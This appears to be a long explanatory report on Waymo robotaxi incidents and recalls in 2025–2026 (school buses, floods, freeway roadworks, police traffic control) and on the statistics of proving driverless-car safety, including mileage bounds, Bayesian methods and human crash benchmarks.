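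Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin district in Texas documented 19 in the first months of the school year. In one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). No one was hurt in any of these cases. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. The company refused, a district spokesman told CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

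Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software includes features to stop the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

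On this account, the car's perception software detected the bus, and the car began to yield. The prediction software then misjudged the situation, and the planning software gave getting out of the way priority over waiting. Two sensible rules conflicted in an ordinary scene, and a change to one part of the software exposed the conflict, although Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as calling the Atlanta incident an "edge case".

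The explanation probably does not cover every case. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations and reported that it appeared only with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Atlanta's count starts in May, so the earliest case there presumably had another cause.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company updated every car between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

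But the violations continued after the repair. The Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, and it reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the district had also tried to help Waymo with training data. Koopman's doubts about retraining are based partly on these events.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the repair was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the repair complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A recall query is a stage of an investigation and can lead to a demand for a new recall,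 but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if the repair made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the repair, while the query came almost a year later. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have followed the repair, even though the weekly number fell from 2.2 to 0.9. NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. The agency's statement does show that the repair did not end the problem.

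Waymo's figure also has gaps, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. For example, the first incident that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to a citation. Several months without citations is still encouraging, and would be consistent with the November repair being incomplete and later changes working better.

### Flooded roads

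The incident that led to Waymo's next recall shows that a car can detect a rare hazard, in this case a deep flood, and still drive into it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, as AccuWeather reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

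At least part of the fault was therefore in how the software chose to respond to the water it had detected. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 had a similar weakness with stationary obstacles in simulation. Waymo's report does not explain why its car slowed without stopping. One difficulty may be that driving slowly through water is often correct. A planner that stopped for every puddle would be unable to drive normally in the rain, and the depth of water is hard to judge from its surface.

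Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This shrank the operational design domain but did not teach the cars to handle floods. NHTSA (2026) noted in its reply that the final remedy was still under development.

The restrictions failed in Atlanta a month later, on 20 May. A sudden downpour flooded the city, and an empty Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service issued an alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

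*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) includes an account from Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer who was riding in another Waymo during the same storm. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and then got itself out. Later, under a bridge, it took the lane with the deeper water while other cars were getting through in the next lane. She said a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car out.

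This is one passenger's account, but together with the San Antonio report it suggests that the software can both miss water and detect it without stopping. A car that enters water at normal speed has apparently not reacted to it. What happened in the church car park also shows that pulling over, the standard response to trouble, can itself put a car in danger.

Waymo paused service in six southern cities because of floods and forecasts of more rain. It had also tracked a storm over the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet in advance, but on 18 November 2026 one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Forecasts can't help with a burst water main, and the company did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a Waymo would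 respond to one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In the spring of 2026 its cars drove into freeway roadworks 13 times, as the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

| Date (2026) | Place | Entries | What the cars did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
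| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on just two days. This fits Koopman and Widen's warning that cars in a fleet can fail together.

Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries to perception, since the cars did not recognise the closure signs. It was vaguer about the Bay Area, saying the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. The first explanation would be another case of conflicting rules, in which a car avoids one danger by driving into a closed lane.

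A passenger's account suggests that a person could easily see the signs of roadworks. Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May with police behind it. He recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. This time it changed the driving software. The update was meant to recognise roadworks better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

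By the autumn Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), on the car news site AutoSpies, cites a later Waymo filing and counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three Waymos drove into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall over cars entering closed lanes, and it was still working on the remedy.

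These repeated failures are evidence against the June repair, but they have two possible explanations. If a closed freeway lane is a single kind of scene, Waymo's engineers had seen it 13 times, tried to fix it and failed. If each arrangement of signs, cones and lorries is a separate kind, the repair may have worked on the spring layouts and done nothing for the autumn ones, as one would expect from Koopman's heavy tail. Waymo could test which explanation is right by running the updated software on recordings of the spring incidents. If the software now kept the cars out of those closures, the autumn layouts would probably be new to it.

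### Following a police officer

California's ban also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it and open a gap ahead, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he stayed behind the police because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing evidently doesn't want anyone to overtake.

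The Waymo had little or no such general caution. The situation may have been an unfamiliar combination of ordinary things, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the car's training had included traffic breaks.

In another incident, on 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The Waymo's software seems not to have kept the order in memory once its sensors could no longer detect the officer.

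Waymo issued a recall over this fault on the same day as its recall over closed lanes. The company said it had finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to judge whether the update works.

### When remote help fails

The school bus incident of 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the sequence of events in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

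An empty Waymo in Austin approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on a clear, dry morning and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The car detected that it needed help, as Koopman requires, and it was stationary, so the agent should have had time to look. The agent still gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet determined why. The software had enough evidence of a school bus to stop the car and query the agent, but it had no effective safeguard against a wrong answer. One option would be to require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, though this would cause some unnecessary waiting.

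Human drivers did no better that morning. Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger cars.

This incident also shows that the violations NHTSA described after the repair don't necessarily mean the repair failed. The November update stopped the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "wait for the bus", but this incident could have happened even if that change worked perfectly. Several faults can cause a car to drive past a stop arm, and the count of violations will keep rising until engineers have fixed all of them.

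Driverless cars can also be delayed when too few remote staff are available to answer their requests. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out of action across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

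Dark traffic lights are fairly ordinary, and by Waymo's account its cars had a suitable rule for them, but meeting thousands on the same day was unusual. Tests of one car at one junction would not have revealed the problem, because a short wait for human confirmation does little harm until hundreds of cars need it at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, but it also removes a human check from junctions where the lights have failed.

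### Earlier crashes and other companies

Two earlier crashes did far more harm than any of these incidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software did calculate that a crash was imminent, it held back from braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to limit false alarms.

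The test driver, who was supposed to be supervising, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The Tempe crash is the clearest case in which an unfamiliar combination, a pedestrian with a bicycle in the middle of a block, led to errors in perception and prediction and then to a death. It also shows how a measure to reduce false alarms can leave too little time to respond to a real hazard.

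In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's recall report explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. The company changed the software to keep the car stationary after such a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service, so the new software was never tested for long on the road.

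One of Waymo's earlier recalls was over wrong predictions of how a towed vehicle would move, and another was over how its cars responded to poles and similar fixed objects, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The first involved an unusual scene, but poles are ordinary street objects.

Roadworks have also featured in crashes in China. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was driving at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, with its driver assistance switched on, when it reached roadworks that had closed the lane. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over. Within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three people died. The driver was meant to supervise the system, but its warning left very little time to react. That August a driverless Baidu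 taxi fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board.

### No rate, and a biased sample

Incident records are good evidence of how cars fail. Engineers could not have learned from crash totals that a car might pass a school bus to get out of its way. In the main school bus fault and in San Antonio, Waymo's cars detected the hazard but responded badly, so the simplest version of Koopman's argument, that a car fails because it does not recognise something strange, does not explain every failure. These failures need a different remedy, because training on more pictures of floods will not help a car that has already detected the water.

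The failure rate in Austin depends on how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met there. The 20 violations would be a rate of 1% if the cars had met 2,000 buses, and 0.01% if they had met 200,000. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report does not include the comparison.

Rising totals are just as hard to interpret. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company was also adding cars, and the Los Angeles Times found from federal data that its crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). CNN identified hundreds of cases in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles. Waymo called them largely isolated and said the overwhelming majority of its rides were uneventful, Scripps News reported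 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the fleet drives millions of miles a week.

Public attention also affects which failures become known. The school bus in the January incident had outside cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and NHTSA opened its first investigation after a television report. A car that misjudges a gap on an empty street at night produces no such video or news report. Waymo appears so often partly because it has the largest fleet and its cars are easy to recognise, so its long list of recalls does not mean that its software is worse than a smaller rival's.

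Some incidents involve familiar hazards. Children near a school are among the first hazards that any developer would plan for, but in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

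## How many miles it takes to establish a crash rate

A fleet's crash record depends partly on luck. A dangerous fleet can go a long time without a serious crash, and a safe one can have two in a week. Statisticians usually allow for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. If a fleet averages λ crashes per mile, its chance of having exactly k crashes in m miles is

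P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

### A record without deaths

For a record with no crashes at all, k is 0 and the formula shrinks to e^(−λm). The same formula works for deaths. Suppose a fleet has driven m miles and nobody has died. To find the highest death rate that is still plausible, set the chance of such a clean record to 5%:

e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λm = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/m

If the true death rate were above 3/m, the fleet would have had at least one death more than 95% of the time, so 3/m is called the 95% upper bound. The chance that the true rate is below 3/m is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people had good reason to believe before the test.

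To show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than human drivers, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between their crashes without having one. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, illustrate this with New York's taxis, which had one crash causing death or serious injury per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 401.4 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches the taxis, or 122.8 million miles for 60% confidence.

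The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Driving to Safety* used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

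### After a death

If someone dies during the test, the fleet has to drive further. The upper bound is then the rate at which there is a 5% chance of one death or none, which makes λm about 4.74 instead of 3. More deaths raise it again:

| Deaths during the test | λm at the upper bound | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
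| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1,556 million |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. A developer that extends the test after each death gets several chances to pass, so an unsafe fleet will pass more than 5% of the time.

Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes much longer than proving that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimate the distance as

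n = r × (z₁ + z₂)² / (h − r)²

where h is the human death rate and r is the fleet's true rate. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a fleet that is 20% safer, r is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, but luck alone would typically move the fleet's count by about 10 in either direction. A test of 5 billion miles would miss the improvement half the time. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

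A large improvement is much easier to prove. A fleet that was 80% safer would have an 87% chance of passing a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths.

### What Waymo's mileage can establish

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which has the largest US fleet, now reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. The next table applies the same formulas to four levels of severity.

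| Crash severity | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one to match it | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to prove a 20% improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reportable | 4.06 | 0.74 million | 24 million | 30 million |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.79 million | 25 million | 33 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 457 million | 589 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11.3 billion |

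The police-reportable rate is from the IIHS study, as given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury and serious-injury rates are Waymo's human benchmarks, and the death rate is RAND's. The top two rates are closer than expected because they come from different studies. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

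Waymo has driven several times the miles needed to prove a 20% improvement in the rate of police-reportable crashes or injury crashes. For serious injuries, it has driven enough to prove an improvement of about 28% or more, but probably not one of 20%.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million minimum for deaths, which it probably passed about a week after its data end. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the US rate for 2025. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and two to 2.32. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to test fatal crashes separately, and includes them in its broader categories. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would need about 55 more years to prove a 20% reduction in deaths, although its fleet is growing.

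Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to demonstrate safety before releasing their cars to the public. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, and drove most of its miles afterwards, so its mileage doesn't refute their conclusion. The public was therefore sharing the road with the cars long before anyone could measure their rate of fatal crashes.

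The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the statistics. Koopman and Wagner's taxi figure is one crash per 134 million miles and Waymo's benchmark is one per 4.8 million, though both describe crashes with a death or serious injury. Different definitions of a serious injury probably explain much of the gap. A fleet would need 401 million miles without such a crash to show that it matches the taxis, but only 14 million to match Waymo's benchmark. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that companies have an incentive to choose whichever baseline makes them look best.

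### Starting from prior evidence

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, the probability assigned to each possible death rate before the test, and then update it with driving data. But few people could honestly specify a probability for every possible death rate, and when deaths are very rare, the details they invent can determine the answer.

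*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most one hundredth of that for human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this belief gives the least favourable result.

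For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a death rate just above the human one. The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1:

e^((p − ε)n) = 19/9, so n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car's death rate per mile is at most one hundredth of the human rate needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that RAND requires, but the shorter test is only as trustworthy as the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure. One who starts at 10% has to multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 171, which takes 476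 million miles, and one who starts at 95% needs no miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simple safety subsystems, like Koopman's checker. But a checker usually depends on learned perception, so it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

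The advantage also disappears after a death. In the same example, their formula gives a requirement of 69 million miles without a death and about 1.56 billion after one, whereas an assessor who uses no prior evidence would need 435 million after one death. Under the stated belief, the car could be almost perfect, with as little as one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so under the least favourable prior it is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

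### Estimating hazards nobody has seen

A crash rate describes the hazards a fleet has already met. To estimate how many it has yet to meet, a developer can use the Good–Turing rule, named after the British mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The developer sorts a log of surprises into kinds and counts how many kinds appear exactly once:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

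N₁ is the number of kinds of surprise seen once, and N is the total number of surprises. If we remove one surprise from the log at random, its kind will be missing from the rest of the log only if it appeared once, which is true of N₁ of the N surprises. The chance that the next surprise on the road is of a new kind is therefore about N₁/N.

Koopman's two hypothetical cars, one with 100 kinds of surprise and the other with 100,000, would each have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. For the first car, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is 0.05, so the chance that the next surprise is a new kind is close to zero. For the second, about 990 kinds would be seen exactly once, so the chance that the next surprise is a new kind is about 0.99.

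Dividing N₁ by the miles driven estimates how often surprises of unseen kinds will occur. For the car with 100,000 kinds, N₁ is 990 after a billion miles, so the estimate is one such surprise every 1.01 million miles. This matches the failure rate after repairs calculated earlier, but the Good–Turing rule requires only the log, not the true frequency of each kind.

A developer could tell the two cars apart in fewer than a billion miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, each car would have about 271 surprises. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, about 18 would be of a kind seen only once, compared with nearly all 271 for the other car. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be 0.07 for the first car and 0.997 for the second. Waymo could therefore test Koopman's premise with its own logs if it records surprises consistently.

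The result depends on how the developer sorts the surprises. If the 100,000 kinds of surprise belong to 1,000 equally common families, sorting the billion-mile log by family gives 0.37 instead of 0.99. The most useful categories would group surprises that a single repair fixes, but engineers may not know what a repair fixes until they have made it.

The log also has to include surprises that caused no crash, and the car often does not detect those. The rule weights every surprise equally, so even if there is only a 1% chance that the next one is new, the surprises not yet logged could include the most dangerous hazard.

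### Software updates

All these calculations assume that the crash rate stays constant, but the software keeps changing. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that drove them. Koopman makes the same point about updates, which he thinks may come weekly.

If Waymo released new software every week, each version would drive about 3.9 million miles. That is enough to detect a large change in injury crashes. But the fleet would need almost four weeks on one version to reach the minimum mileage for serious injuries, and about 16 months to reach the minimum for deaths. In practice, nobody can measure the death rate of a single version before the next one replaces it.

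Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that recent releases account for a growing share. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. The August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses would barely have changed the pooled crash rate, since no one was hurt in the known cases. The vehicles also change; in October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle was joining the fleet.

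Steady improvement over time does not solve this problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, occasions when a test driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues later argued that such trends are useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Even if most updates improve the car, the latest one might make it much worse, and the trend would not show this until the failures began.

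Old miles do not become worthless after an update, however. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much they count for in their example of a car that has completed its 69 million clean miles:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The old version needed fewer because the assessor had a strong prior belief that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver. Tests that could raise confidence in "no worse" to 99% would therefore save a great deal of driving.

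### New cities and changing roads

The same table applies when a car moves to a new city, if confidence in the software is replaced by confidence that the city is no more dangerous for the car. Human drivers' crash rates differ a lot between cities. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

Waymo's average across five cities is therefore weak evidence about its newest ones. By June 2026, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers there would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 15% chance, approximately, of having none. In Austin, where Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles, the chance of having none was about 3%.

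A crash rate measured in one city may not hold in another, even in the same country. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that IIHS found Waymo's overall crash rate to be 4% higher than the human rate in Austin, but far lower across all the cities studied. The Austin result may be due to chance, because the data end in 2024, when Waymo had presumably driven little there.

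Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). None of the cities in its safety data gets much snow, so the data provide almost no evidence of how its cars will handle a Toronto winter. The data also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks in 2026.

Roads and human drivers also change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A fleet could therefore meet an old benchmark and still be more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

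### Failures that a whole fleet shares

The Poisson model treats each crash as a separate event, but cars running the same software can fail together. Suppose that every fatal event kills c people, perhaps because one bad update affects many cars. At the same average death rate, these events are c times rarer, so the chance of a record without deaths rises from e^(−λm) to e^(−λm/c). The distance needed rises from 3/λ to

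3c/λ

If deaths came in groups of ten, a fleet would need to drive about 2.75 billion miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matches the death rate of human drivers.

Miles are the wrong measure for some failures that affect many cars at once. If each year carried a 1% chance of a faulty update or a citywide emergency that caused 100 deaths across the fleet, this would add an average of one death a year. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, so its death rate would rise by about 0.5 per 100 million miles, nearly half the human rate. But in 99 years out of 100, no such event would occur. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1% annual chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without such an event. A larger fleet would not shorten the wait, because it would face the same number of updates and emergencies each year, and each one would put more cars at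 risk.

This example is invented, but Waymo's cars have already failed in groups. Their 13 entries into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026 may amount to only about three independent events.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that miles are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later Bayesian work that drops this assumption. Better statistics can make a safety claim more cautious, but they can't replace the missing years of experience. Developers can reduce the danger directly by installing each update on a few cars first, so that a fault shows up before it reaches the whole fleet. This would not help with a citywide power cut, which affects every car at once, whatever software version it runs.

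## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to measure how often they have injury crashes. To compare that rate with human driving, researchers also need a benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to the places and roads where Waymo's cars drive. They build it from police records and traffic counts, and some of their choices can change the result from "much safer" to "more dangerous".

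### Building the benchmark

For its human baseline, Waymo starts with state records of crashes and miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and removes freeway data, because its own results leave out freeways. For both Waymo and human drivers, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes. Police records don't count a parked car, or one that nothing touched, as a vehicle in the crash, so Waymo drops such cases from its own record.

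The definition of a crash affects the comparison most, because the federal records of driverless cars include many minor bumps that human drivers would never report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, counted 372 reported crashes involving driverless Waymo cars on public roads between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. Without adjusting for the difference in what gets reported, Waymo's crash rate appears 83% higher.

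Waymo avoids this mismatch by comparing only crashes with an outcome that both sets of records show fairly clearly, such as an injury or an airbag deployment.

Waymo then corrects the human rate for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which make up 32% of the total by a national estimate. It divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, the estimated share of crashes that are reported. In its current benchmark, this raises the human rate from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without the correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

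The 32% is uncertain because it combines several sources and may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Estimates for crashes with only property damage are even less certain. Waymo's explanation gives the unreported share as 60% in one passage and 69.7% in another, which would mean multiplying the police count by 2.5 or 3.3. Waymo's main results don't use that correction. They also don't correct for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries, because no good estimate exists. If some of those crashes go unreported, the benchmark makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

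The last step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If the fleet has 2.4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 14% below the citywide human rate but 50% below the rate for people driving on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment with small map cells and publishes its mileage in each one.

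### Waymo's newest figures

The counts below cover Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. They are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals use the Poisson method.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
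| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last interval is wide because it depends on only three crashes. A fleet with three observed crashes could plausibly have a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance. Human drivers would be expected to have 58, so the fleet's crash rate is plausibly 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

These intervals don't include the uncertainty in the benchmark. But chance could plausibly explain the gap in serious-injury crashes only if the benchmark were more than six times the true human rate.

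The count of three serious-injury crashes may be less reliable than the benchmark. Waymo's previous release, which covers driving through March 2026, implies the same three crashes, against about 50 expected. If both counts are complete, the cars then drove another 50 million miles without a serious-injury crash. However, Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until the report arrives, so the counts for recent quarters may be incomplete.

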